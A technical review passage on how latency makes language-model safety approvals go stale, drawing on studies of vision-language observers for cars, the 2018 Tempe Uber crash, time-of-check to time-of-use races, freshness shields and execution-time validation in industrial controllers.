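The last figure is optimistic for a single model. A model that takes 2 seconds per frame and handles one frame at a time can start on a new frame only every 2 seconds. The wait can then also be 2 seconds, and the car may need 78.75 metres. Starting on a frame every second would require a second copy of the model.

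Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctioning equipment, uses a similar time budget. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the time from when a fault occurs to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted. Detection and reaction together have to fit into this interval. The term applies to semantic hazards only by analogy, because they are not faults in the car, but the reasoning is the same.

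Suppose burning debris comes into view 50 metres ahead of the car, and the hazardous event is the moment when the car can no longer stop in time. That moment comes after $(50 - 18.75)/15$, or about 2.1 seconds. An observer that takes one frame a second and needs 0.5 seconds to give a verdict may use up 1.5 seconds, which leaves 0.6 seconds for the fallback to take over and the brakes to engage. A 2-second verdict leaves 0.1 seconds even if a frame captures the debris at once. So a verdict that is fast enough for this car on an open road may be much too slow on a bend, where the same debris comes into view later.

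### A semantic observer on one graphics card

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a vision-language model could meet a budget of this kind. They ran Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained for robotics, on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. In their proposed design, the model examines a few recent camera frames once or twice a second and answers "Normal" or "Anomaly". If it reports an anomaly with high confidence, a fail-safe controller takes over. The study used recorded images and videos, so no car acted on the verdicts.

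Without optimisation, the model needed about 25 seconds per frame. The researchers report cutting this to about 500 milliseconds with a faster routine for attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to each other, and with quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits. Quantization can't have contributed much, because the model took only 485 milliseconds on video with the faster routine and ordinary 16-bit weights. Shorter answers may account for part of the fifty-fold gain, since the video tests capped answers at three tokens and the researchers do not report how long the slow version's answers were.

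The video test used 224 clips from practice material for the British driving theory test. For each verdict, the model received five frames taken one second apart.

| Weight format | Latency | Hazards caught | False alarms on normal scenes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 485 ms | 77.3% | 47% | 59.8% |
| 8-bit (INT8) | 787 ms | 75.8% | 45% | 60.6% |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 436 ms | 10.6% | 10% | 68.7% |

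NF4 was only 49 milliseconds faster than the 16-bit weights and made the observer miss nine hazards in ten. It still had the highest overall accuracy, because most scenes were normal and it answered "Normal" about 90 per cent of the time. On still images, NF4 had performed slightly better than the 8-bit format, so engineers who tested only on those could have installed it without noticing the problem. The headline figure of 500 milliseconds is for a different 4-bit format, NVFP4, for which the researchers report no accuracy results.

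Runwal and colleagues also analysed the hazards under ISO 26262, which grades risks from A to D, with D the most serious. They graded a missed hazard D and set a target of catching at least 90 per cent of hazards, with a second detector as a backup. They graded the NF4 failure D as well and prohibited the format for video. They graded false alarms and excessive latency B. Their targets were for at least 80 per cent of alarms to be genuine and for latency to stay within 1 second, with a separate timer to enforce the limit.

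The grade for latency seems too low, because a warning that arrives too late to brake has the same result as a missed hazard. The 1-second limit also doesn't depend on speed or viewing distance, although in one second the car in the example above travels 15 metres and a car on a motorway travels about 30.

Runwal and colleagues conclude that the system meets the target for false alarms and falls 13 percentage points short of the target for missed hazards, but these results come from different tests. The false-alarm result comes from still images of damaged and undamaged roads, where 82.8 per cent of the model's alarms were genuine but it caught only 47 per cent of the damage. On video it caught 77.3 per cent of hazards, but only 37.8 per cent of its alarms were genuine, so the video observer missed both targets. The 82.8 per cent also depends on the test set, in which 79 per cent of the images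 showed damage. If only 1 per cent had shown damage, about one alarm in 80 would have been genuine at the same error rates. The researchers say that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it catches enough hazards.

To reduce false alarms, they propose that the fail-safe controller take over only after several alarms in a row. If an observer runs once a second and must raise three alarms in a row, the second and third add 2 seconds, or 30 metres of travel at 15 m/s. The 1-second latency limit applies to each verdict and does not include this wait.

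Runwal and colleagues argue that half a second is acceptable because "semantic anomalies evolve over seconds, not milliseconds". They did not test this or measure how soon after a hazard appeared the model first reported it. The claim is plausible for a burning vehicle, which may block a lane for an hour, but a child can follow a ball into the road in under a second. Even a long-lasting hazard may come into view late. The relevant interval runs from the first frame in which the model could recognise the danger to the last moment when braking would still help, which can be much shorter than the time over which the danger develops.

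### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car used radar, lidar and cameras with conventional driving software, and no language model. The crash is still relevant because the software, by design, delayed braking while it checked whether the danger was real, and investigators recorded the timing to within about a tenth of a second.

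According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, or about 20 m/s. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible and the software recognised an emergency.

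Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a more abrupt change in braking than it normally allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 metres in that second, which ended 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out full braking if that could no longer prevent the collision.

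If the car had instead braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency, it would have hit her at about 8 m/s rather than 17. This simple calculation ignores the time that brakes take to build up force. Uber's limit on abrupt braking would have stretched that build-up to 1.4 seconds, so most of the benefit would have disappeared even without the one-second wait. The wait was one of several design choices that kept the car from slowing down. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road while her phone distracted her, not the wait, as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

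Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking active. In reality, that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulation, it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. Often the car didn't have to stop to avoid her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. With a one-second verification, the system would have had only 0.4 seconds left to brake.

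The crash is also a test of the claim that anomalies evolve over seconds. The woman was within radar range for 5.6 seconds, which fits the claim, but in the forward camera recordings she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have had to start about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop short of her, so an observer relying on the camera would have had about 0.6 seconds to respond. If it took one frame a second and needed half a second for a verdict, it would have succeeded only if it had taken a frame within about a tenth of a second of her becoming visible. A better night camera would have given it more time, and investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much further than one of the recordings suggests. A half-second verdict would probably have been too slow for this crash, but one crash can't show how fast semantic hazards usually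 develop.

Waiting for several alarms in a row and Uber's action suppression both give the system time to rule out a false alarm. If the alarm is genuine, the car keeps moving towards the hazard during that time.

### Fast control with older context

A faster program can act between a slow model's answers, as in the networked controllers that Du and Chan survey. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) uses the same division of work to assign computing tasks for vehicles.

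*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to steering a simulated car. It builds on LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model with seven billion parameters. The simulator advances in ticks of 50 milliseconds, but LMDrive takes about 89 milliseconds per decision, so it decides on every second tick and repeats its last command in between. Li and colleagues kept the large model and added a network about a twentieth of its size. The large model updates its internal summary of the scene and the driving instructions every four ticks, or five times a second. The small network combines this summary with the newest camera frame and computes a new path on every tick.

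The summary is at most three ticks, or 150 milliseconds, out of date, so the researchers trained the small network with summaries of randomly varying age. On 32 short routes, the car completed an average of 94.0 per cent of each route, against 37.0 per cent for LMDrive. To measure how much of this came from fresh control, they also ran the new network on every second tick only, and the car completed 82.1 per cent. Acting on every tick therefore added about 12 percentage points, and it also cut red-light violations by a third.

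The new system did not drive more safely overall. It had 11.2 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for LMDrive. This rate already accounts for the car travelling further, though the car also met more traffic, and Li and colleagues accept that the network had not learned to handle traffic safely. The simulator waited for each command. A complete step took a median of 58 milliseconds, slightly longer than a tick, so the system would have fallen behind on a real road.

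These results show that a fast controller can make good use of context up to 150 milliseconds old, but not where the limit is, because the researchers did not test older summaries while the car was driving. They also tested a controller rather than a guardrail. The controller's small network receives the newest frame, so it can brake for a car that has just pulled out even if the summary is out of date, whereas an approval stays the same whatever the camera shows next. The context was also fresher than in a language-model guardrail, which often bases its verdict on an image half a second to several seconds old.

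## When a correct approval goes stale

An approval is stale if action $a$ was admissible in the situation $x_t$ that the model examined but is no longer admissible when it takes effect, $K$ control periods later. With $g = 1$ for an admissible action and $g = 0$ for an inadmissible one, as before, this means

$$g(a, x_t) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad g(a, x_{t+K}) = 0.$$

The model judged the situation correctly and the action is unsafe anyway.

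### Slow verdicts, wrong verdicts and old data

Staleness is easy to confuse with three other problems, but each can occur without it. The driverless warehouse cart can illustrate all four.

| Problem | Example | Admissible when checked | Admissible when the cart acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow verdict | The model takes ten seconds to approve entering an empty aisle behind a locked gate | Yes | Yes |
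| Wrong verdict | The model answers at once, but mistakes a ladder across the aisle for shelving | No | No |
| Old data | The checker uses a year-old floor plan to confirm that a pillar is out of the way, and the pillar has not moved | Yes | Yes |
| Stale approval | The model correctly approves a clear aisle in 0.2 seconds, and a forklift backs into it 0.1 seconds after the image | Yes | No |

A slow verdict is more likely to go stale because the plant has more time to change. But in the locked aisle nothing can change, so the only effect of the delay is a ten-second wait. A wrong approval can also turn out to be harmless by luck. If someone carries the ladder away before the cart arrives, there is no accident, and the model's mistake won't appear in the accident log. Rejections can go stale too, as when the cart takes a detour around an aisle that has since cleared. This usually only wastes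 time, unless the fallback is risky.

Kopetz and Steiner (2024), in *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the underlying fault in control systems generally. A program may compute a command correctly from a sensor reading, but the reading describes the plant at one instant and the command acts on it at a later one. Their example is a car approaching a rock. With illustrative figures, if the car travels at 15 m/s and the brakes act 0.2 seconds after the reading, the car is by then 3 metres closer to the rock than the program assumed.

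Their remedy is to fix the schedule in advance, so that the sensors, program and actuators all act at set times. If the designers know that the brakes will act exactly 0.2 seconds after the reading, the program can subtract the 3 metres. This is harder with a language model because its answer time varies. The software could hold every verdict for a fixed time, but that wait would have to be long enough for the slowest one. Even with a fixed delay, the program could not predict whether a worker will step into the aisle.

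### The race between check and use

Programmers have known a version of this problem since the 1970s and call it a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, define it as a flaw in which a program checks a property of an object and then acts as though that property still holds when it no longer does. They trace the idea to two earlier research projects on operating system security.

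Their main example is a Unix program that runs with an administrator's full rights and has to save data for an ordinary user. The program checks whether the user may write to the file `/tmp/X`. If so, it opens `/tmp/X` and writes the data. After the check but before the program opens the file, an attacker deletes it and makes the name `/tmp/X` point to the system's password file. The check was correct for the original file, but the program now opens the password file, which the user had no right to change.

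An attacker can exploit the flaw only if they can change something the check relied on in the interval between the check and the use. If only trusted users can alter the directory containing the file, the interval does no harm. A locked gate across a warehouse aisle has the same effect. A public road has no such gate, and pedestrians, other vehicles and the car's own motion constantly change the scene without any attacker.

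An attacker has to time a change to fall between the check and the action, which is often a very short gap. A plant changes whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it, so engineers can estimate the risk from ordinary recordings. But software can often close the gap. A Unix program can open a file once and then refer to it by a file descriptor, a number that stays tied to that file even if someone reassigns its name. Software agents can similarly check a version number before they act. An autonomous vehicle has no equivalent way to keep a pedestrian from moving after an action is approved.

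### Age and expiry dates

Network engineers have a measure that is close to grounding age. *The Age of Information* (2016) considers a monitor that receives status updates from a distant source. If the newest update to have arrived by time $t$ carries the timestamp $u(t)$, its age is

$$\Delta(t) = t - u(t),$$

and the age of information is the average of this over time. Suppose a car reports its position once a second and each report takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. The age is 0.2 seconds when a report arrives and climbs to 1.2 seconds just before the next one, so the average is 0.7.

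An update's age is measured from when the source generates it, so sending an old reading quickly does not make it fresher. *Update or Wait* (2016), a study of when a source should send its next update, describes an extreme case in which a source generates two updates at the same instant and delivers them without delay. The second adds nothing because the source had not changed in between. Similarly, asking a model twice about the same image may catch an error of judgement, but the second approval is no fresher than the first.

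Grounding age is this age when the action takes effect, counted in control periods. It cannot show whether the approval is still correct, because old information can still be true. Some network measures therefore also consider content. *Average Age of Changed Information in the Internet of Things* (2020) proposes one that combines elapsed time with changes in content, and cites another, the age of incorrect information, that combines elapsed time with the size of the error. Even a large error may not invalidate an approval. If an approval relies on a network losing no more than 10 per cent of its messages, and the loss rises from 2 to 9 per cent, the old reading is badly wrong but the approval is still correct.

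Real-time databases use a simpler rule, in which each reading has an expiry date. Kang (2024), in *Limitations of Validity Intervals in Data Freshness Management*, explains that a reading counts as fresh until a set time, its validity interval, has passed since the last update. If it expires while a program is still analysing it, the program fetches a new reading and starts again. This can go on forever, so Kang proposes that engineers first check that

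$$VI \ge R + A,$$

where $VI$ is the validity interval, $R$ is the time to retrieve the reading and $A$ is the time to analyse it. If an aisle can be trusted to stay clear for 1.5 seconds and the model needs 2 seconds to judge an image, the guardrail would keep starting again and the cart would never move.

Kang also suggests letting the program finish as long as the reading was fresh when it began. That is reasonable for a traffic report, but in a guardrail it would let every stale approval through, because a stale approval is one that was correct at the time of the model's reading. Another of Kang's objections, that a fixed interval ignores how much the value is changing, is more useful here. Such an interval can be too long when the plant is changing quickly and needlessly short when it is steady.

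### Replaying an action against a later situation

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik measured how quickly verdicts change in five simulators of self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their own settings while running. DeltaIoT simulates a wireless sensor network, and Simtune simulates the management of computing resources in data centres and on machines nearer to users. mRUBiS simulates software that repairs and tunes its own architecture. Switch simulates a service that relies on machine learning, Simdex simulates a system that dispatches computing jobs, and none of the five simulates a robot or a vehicle.

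The network behind DeltaIoT has 15 long-range radio nodes on a campus of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, according to *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023). The nodes pass messages towards a central gateway, and some messages are lost to interference. Transmitting at higher power loses fewer messages but uses more energy. A controller adjusts the power, and a guardrail could check each adjustment against the limit on packet loss.

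Shraga and colleagues took recordings from the simulators. A conventional program, the reference checker, judged each of the controller's proposed actions against the situation at the time and against the situation $K$ steps later, where $K$ is again the latency in control periods, rounded up. The action and the rule stayed the same, so any difference in the verdict came from the change in the situation.

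The replay measures how quickly verdicts change along paths that the delay did not affect, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the controller had waited. For example, when rising interference meant a node needed more power at once, the recorded controller may have raised the power immediately and kept the losses low. If the increase had waited eight steps for approval, the losses could have built up, and every later situation would have been different. Longer shifts also leave out more of each recording, because the last $K$ steps have no later situation to compare with. Part of any difference between delays may therefore come from the change in the sample.

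### Three rates with three denominators

Shraga and colleagues report three rates that look similar but measure different things. A made-up recording of 1,000 proposed actions shows how they differ. At the check, 600 actions are admissible and 400 are not. Eight steps later, 90 of the 600 have become inadmissible and 110 of the 400 have become admissible.

A language model judges the same actions and approves 500. When it checks them, 450 are admissible and 50 are not. By the time the actions take effect, 60 of the 450 have become inadmissible, and 40 of the 50 are still inadmissible.

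| Rate | What it counts | Out of | In the example | Reported at $K = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | Verdicts that differ, in either direction | All proposed actions | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 5.3 to 48.4% across five simulators |
| Approval expiry | Actions that have become inadmissible | Approvals that were correct when checked | 90 / 600 = 15% | 3.4 to 24.7% across five simulators |
| Invalidity at use | Actions that are inadmissible when they take effect | All of one language model's approvals | 100 / 500 = 20% | 11.5 to 36.8% across four models, in DeltaIoT |

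Only approval expiry measures the rate of stale approvals. Verdict change also counts actions that became safe, which an approval gate would only have delayed unnecessarily. Invalidity at use counts both approvals that went stale and approvals that were misjudged. In the example, 60 of the 100 invalid approvals had gone stale and 40 were wrong from the start, but a reader could not work out that split from the 20 per cent figure alone.

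The four language models were Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with one billion, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not measure how often the models were wrong at the time of the check, so we can't tell how much of the 11.5 to 36.8 per cent is due to staleness. The rates also can't be used to rank the models, because a model that approves an action only when packet loss is very low will have few failed approvals, even if it rejects many good actions.

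These models are small or old by current standards, and better ones would probably make fewer mistakes at the check, but approvals would still go stale. In the same simulator, 24.0 per cent of the reference checker's approvals expired within eight steps, even though the study counts every one of them as correct when checked.

### When a faster model barely helps

In two of the simulators, nearly 48 per cent of verdicts had already changed after a single step, so a faster model may not be enough to prevent stale approvals. The highest rate in any simulator after eight steps was 48.4 per cent, so almost all of the change in those two came in the first step.

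A short calculation shows why the rate might stop there. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are admissible, and suppose that the situation at the check gives no information about the later one. The verdict then changes from approve to reject with probability $p(1-p)$, and from reject to approve with the same probability, so the total is

$$2p(1-p).$$

This is never more than 50 per cent, and it is 48 per cent when $p$ is 0.4 or 0.6. A rate near 48 per cent after one step is therefore about what we would expect if the old situation were almost useless for predicting the new one. Other patterns could produce the same rate, but whatever the pattern, using a model that answered in one step instead of eight would leave the rate nearly unchanged.

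Speed matters much more in a plant that changes slowly. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of making an approval expire permanently, about 7.7 per cent of approvals expire within eight steps, compared with 1 per cent within one step.

The length of a step also matters, because $K$ counts each simulator's own steps, not seconds. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes the cycles of the DeltaIoT network as lasting "a number of minutes", with a chance to change the settings in each cycle. If one simulator step stands for one cycle, eight steps are far longer than a language model needs for a verdict, and a verdict rounds up to $K = 1$ whether it takes a millisecond or 2 seconds. The approval may still expire because interference differs from one cycle to the next, but the model's speed has little to do with it. In that case, the 24.0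 per cent for DeltaIoT measures how unstable the network is over many minutes, rather than the effect of waiting 2 seconds for a verdict.

### An expiry date for each approval

Shraga and colleagues propose the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which estimates how long each approval will last. It works when the safety condition depends on a single measured number, such as packet loss. Let $z_t$ be the reading at the check and $\theta$ the threshold it must not exceed. The safe margin is

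$$m_t = \theta - z_t.$$

If the reading can change by at most $v$ in one step, it can change by at most $Kv$ in $K$ steps. The approval therefore stays correct as long as $Kv \le m_t$, and dividing by $v$ gives the validity horizon:

$$H_t = \frac{m_t}{v}.$$

With a true upper limit for $v$, this would be a proof. The Shield has no such limit, so it estimates the horizon from the reading's recent volatility, a smoothed measure of how much the reading has changed from step to step. The Shield lets the approval through if the grounding age is within the horizon, and otherwise switches to the fallback. This check takes a few arithmetic operations and requires neither another call to the language model nor a model of how the plant behaves.

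Suppose packet loss must not exceed 0.10 and the latest reading is 0.06, which leaves a margin of 0.04. If the volatility is 0.004 per step, the horizon is $0.04/0.004 = 10$ steps, so an approval passes at $K = 8$. Even if the loss rose by 0.004 at every step, it would reach 0.092 after 8 steps.

If the volatility is 0.008, the horizon falls to 5 steps and the Shield switches to the fallback. A steady rise at that rate would take the loss to 0.124 by the eighth step. But readings often fluctuate. If the loss rises or falls by 0.008 at random at each step, the chance that it is above 0.10 after eight steps is 9 in 256, or about 3.5 per cent. In the other cases the fallback would have been unnecessary.

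The Shield can also treat an approval as valid for too long. Suppose the volatility is 0.004 again, so the approval passes with a horizon of 10 steps. Three steps later, someone switches on a transmitter nearby and the loss jumps to 0.15. The action takes effect five steps after that, while the Shield still treats the approval as valid. The earlier readings gave no sign of the transmitter, so no way of smoothing them could have predicted the jump.

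### What the Shield achieved

The researchers compared the full Shield with a version that let every approval through and with two versions that used only half the information. The table gives the percentage of correct approvals that expired within eight steps.

| Simulator | No shield | Margin only | Volatility only | Full Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Simtune | 24.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
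| mRUBiS | 13.8 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Switch | 6.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Simdex | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The Shield cut expiry by 82 to 100 per cent, and the differences are too consistent across repeated runs to be due to chance. Volatility on its own had almost no effect in three of the simulators, which makes sense because a slow change is still dangerous when the reading is close to the limit.

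Margin alone brought expiry down to zero everywhere, but this doesn't show that it is better than the full Shield, because each percentage counts only the approvals that a version let through. A shield that rejected 999 actions in 1,000 and let through only the safest would also score zero. To tell a selective shield from one that rejects too many safe actions, engineers need to know how often it uses the fallback and how well the plant performs.

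Shraga and colleagues measured performance in the DeltaIoT simulator at a delay of eight steps. Each run receives a reward, and values closer to zero are better. The average reward was −960 both without a shield and with the full Shield. Margin alone scored −1,050, and a stricter version with a deadline scored −1,200. The Shield avoided the losses of these more cautious versions in this simulator, which suggests that it was reasonably selective.

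However, the reward did not improve, even though the share of correct approvals that expired fell from a quarter to zero. Perhaps the reward hardly penalises a period of high packet loss, or perhaps the fallbacks lost as much reward as they saved. The test therefore does not show that stale approvals did much harm, as measured by the simulator's reward. The researchers also used only one simulator, one delay and one set of Shield settings, so it is unclear how much the results depend on those choices.

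### The freshness contract

Shraga and colleagues also require, more generally, that every approval be correct when checked and still valid when used, which they call a freshness contract. To make this enforceable, each approval includes the situation and action that the model checked, the time of the observation, an expiry time or a rule for rechecking, and a fallback that suits the plant.

For the warehouse cart, the record might list an approval to enter aisle 4 at 2 m/s, based on an image taken at 10:02:14.0, with an expiry time of 10:02:15.2 and a fallback of stopping at the entrance. If the model needs 1.5 seconds, this approval would expire before it arrived. Under the contract, the cart would stop every time, and the designers would learn that they need a faster model, a slower cart or an aisle that changes less.

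The Shield is one way to set the expiry time. Where engineers can prove a limit on how fast the plant changes, they can use a proved horizon instead of an estimate. Either method needs a timestamp that records when the camera took the image. Suppose the control period is 0.25 seconds and the software instead stamps the image when it reaches the server, half a second later. An approval that is 9 periods old then appears to be 7 periods old, and passes with a horizon of 8.

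The contract also depends on the fallback, and DeltaIoT has a strong one, more harmless than any available to a car on a motorway. In the version that *ActivFORMS* (2019) describes, if no valid setting is available, the nodes transmit at full power and send duplicates of every message, which uses more energy but keeps message losses low.

The researchers tested the Shield with the reference checker's approvals and tested the language models without the Shield, so they have no results for the two together. In DeltaIoT, the combination might work better than either set of results suggests. If a model wrongly approves an action when packet loss is 0.12, the margin is already negative and the Shield will reject the action. But the Shield can do this only because the safety condition is a number that ordinary software can compare with a limit. When ordinary software can check the condition, there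 is little reason to use a language model.

Semantic hazards, the main reason for using a language model, seldom come with such a number. When a ball rolls across a clear road, for example, there is no obvious measure of how close the scene is to becoming dangerous. The hazard screen that Greer and colleagues describe might provide a substitute in the difference between CLIP's two scores, which software can compute for every frame. The Shield would then depend on that difference changing gradually as a danger develops, but it may well jump from one frame to the next when a child runs out from behind a parked car.

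## Where the last check runs

An expiry time limits how long an approval lasts, but the plant can change before then, so some component has to check the plant's state again just before the action. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that what this last check can guarantee depends mainly on where it runs and what it compares, and much less on its speed. They built a program called XAIR, which receives each command together with the conditions it relies on and retests those conditions before releasing the command. XAIR was the slowest check in their tests, but it stopped every command that an earlier change had made invalid. The fastest check released all of those commands because it read a local copy of the plant's state that was never refreshed. Outperforming such a check is weak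 evidence, so most of the support for their argument comes from the other experiments.

### From decision to effect

In the main example, an assembly station's conveyor has stopped while the station waits. A planner built on a language model decides to restart the conveyor, which is allowed only if the line is in run mode and the gripper is open. Before the command takes effect, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. If the restart still goes through, the conveyor starts while the operator is working on it.

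A programmable controller beside the line sets the line's mode and holds the authoritative record of it. XAIR runs on another machine and reads a copy of the mode from a shared data store, which the controller updates after each change. The times below are illustrative.

| Instant | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planner proposes the restart, and an operator has to confirm it | 0 ms |
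| Validation | XAIR tests the conditions against the store | 2,000 ms |
| Last check | A gateway tests them again | 2,005 ms |
| Release | The gateway sends the command towards the controller | 2,007 ms |
| Effect | The controller starts the conveyor | 2,015 ms |

Suppose an update takes 4 milliseconds to get from the controller to the store. The last check, at 2,005 milliseconds, then uses the line's mode as it was at 2,001. It misses an operator's pause at 2,010, which comes after the check, and also one at 2,003, which reaches the store only at 2,007. The unprotected interval therefore runs from 2,001 to 2,015 milliseconds.

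A faster check or network would shorten this interval but could not remove it. The controller can accept a pause at any moment, even just after sending the update that the check will use. The line can also change while the command travels back to the controller. The same is true of any copy, however often the controller refreshes it.

D'Agati and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, in which the store tests the conditions and records the authorisation in one indivisible step. This puts all authorisations and updates in order, so an auditor can later identify commands that were still on their way to the controller when a change was made. The procedure does not shorten the interval, because the command still has to travel from the store to the controller.

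The researchers measured the interval by pausing an emulated line at set times after submitting a restart. On a test network inside one server, at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission escaped the check. The same was true at 20 to 40 milliseconds on a local wireless network, and over a long-distance link from 160 milliseconds up to 200, the longest delay they tried. On the single-server network, only 1 to 2 milliseconds passed between the last check and the release. Most of the interval therefore came from copying the state, sending the command and waiting for the controller to act, delays that a faster check would not change.

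### Checking where the state is owned

The controller can eliminate the gap between the check and the restart because it both records the pause and restarts the conveyor. It runs in scans, one every 10 milliseconds in these tests. If it checks the line's mode and starts the conveyor in the same scan, no pause can come between the two steps. A later pause takes effect from the next scan and stops the conveyor, but the start was still correct.

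The controller can make this check in two ways. With a local interlock, it tests the condition directly and starts the conveyor only if the line is in run mode. With a version-conditional command, the controller keeps a number that it increases whenever the mode changes, and it sends the number to the store along with the mode. If the number was 17 at the last check, the restart command carries 17, and the controller executes it only if its own number is still 17. Databases and web servers have long used similar conditional writes. Here the command has to carry the number because the planner never communicates with the controller.

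The table shows how many restarts the emulated controller executed when the researchers paused the line shortly after submission, and when they paused and then resumed it.

| Check at the controller | Executed while the line was paused | Executed after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Local interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

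D'Agati and colleagues distinguish measurements from conformance tests, whose outcome follows from the design. The zero counts are conformance results, because a controller that checks the mode within the scan cannot restart a line it has recorded as paused. Such tests can expose a faulty implementation, for example one that garbles the version number or also blocks valid commands, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs. The 567 stale restarts are a measurement, though the rate depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line. Only the length and position of the unprotected interval are informative about other plants.

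The researchers repeated the test on OpenPLC, an open-source program that turns a computer into an industrial controller. About one in six restarts went ahead on a paused line when there was no check at the controller, compared with none of 180 with either kind of check. The conveyor in both experiments was simulated as a value in software, so a test with a physical controller and wiring has yet to be done.

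The guarantee for version-conditional commands also depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Only the controller changes the state | Another program pauses the line without increasing the number, and the restart goes ahead |
| The number increases with every relevant change | A pause leaves the number at 17, and the restart goes ahead |
| Each update carries the state and its number together | The store pairs the old "running" with the new number 18, and the controller accepts a restart based on it |
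| No number recurs while a command that carries it is waiting | An old command matches a new situation by coincidence |
| The controller checks and acts in one scan | A pause comes between the check and the start |

The OpenPLC program met the fourth assumption only within a single run. Its counter reset to zero after a restart, and it also wrapped around to zero after about 327 seconds. This did no harm in the experiment because commands expired within seconds. But if a command waited ten minutes for a person to confirm it, the counter could reach that command's number again during the wait.

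### An undone pause

Suppose the operator pauses the line, takes out a damaged part and resumes the line while the restart command is waiting. At the last check the line is in run mode and the gripper is open, so both conditions hold, although the part that the planner expected may be gone. Some plants will want the restart to go ahead anyway and others will not. Checking a version number gives them that choice, because the two mode changes have raised it from 17 to 19, while a check that tests only the conditions cannot detect the pause.

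In the experiment, gates that only rechecked the conditions released all 250 restarts after an undone pause, while gates that also compared versions released none. Each gate still released all 125 valid commands. Both results follow from the design. The more informative result is that Open Policy Agent, a general program for checking rules, behaved like XAIR. It released all 250 commands when given only the conditions and none when also given the version numbers. The protection therefore comes from comparing versions and does not depend on XAIR.

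Moving the check to the controller does not solve this problem by itself. As the earlier table shows, the interlock executed 285 of 1,000 restarts after a pause and resume, about as many as a controller with no check. The interlock tests the mode at the right moment, but by then the mode is "running" again.

XAIR records the version at validation, after the planner decides. If the operator pauses and resumes the line while the language model is generating its answer, the version is already 19 when XAIR first reads it, and the restart passes. To detect this, the system would have to record the version with the observation the model receives.

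XAIR handles stop commands separately and never makes them wait for its checks, since a stop should not fail because a data store is unavailable. Once XAIR has authorised a stop, it blocks any command for the same machine that a planner decided on earlier and that has not yet passed its last check. A restart went out after the stop in 238 of 330 trials without this rule, and in none of 330 with it.

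### What a version check costs

A version check also revokes valid commands when a harmless change increases the number. If such changes come at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per second, and the system compares the version $\Delta$ seconds after recording it, the chance of no change in between is $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. The share of valid commands that the check revokes is therefore

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}.$$

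| Time between recording and comparing the version | 10 changes a second | 1 change a second | 1 change a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| 500 ms | 99.3% | 39% | 0.8% |

At ten changes a second, a 5-millisecond check between recording and comparing the version causes little trouble, but a half-second model call there makes the version check useless. If the changes come at regular intervals instead, the share of approvals revoked is $\lambda\Delta$, capped at 100 per cent, where $\lambda$ is the rate of changes and $\Delta$ is the time between recording and comparing. This gives 5 per cent for the short check and 100 per cent for the model call. In most of D'Agati and colleagues' tests, the better of the two formulas came within 7 percentage points of the measured rate. On small embedded boards it was off by up to 13 points, usually because it predicted too few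 revocations.

Designers can lower $\lambda$ by limiting the version to the variables a command depends on. When XAIR used one version for all the data in the store, 100 unrelated updates a second revoked 64 per cent of valid commands on the test network. None were revoked when the version covered only the variables in the command's conditions. Another test used versions at the controller, which owned the line's mode and three other variables that together changed 300 times a second. No valid restarts went ahead when one version covered everything the controller owned, but it refused none of 800 when the version covered only the mode.

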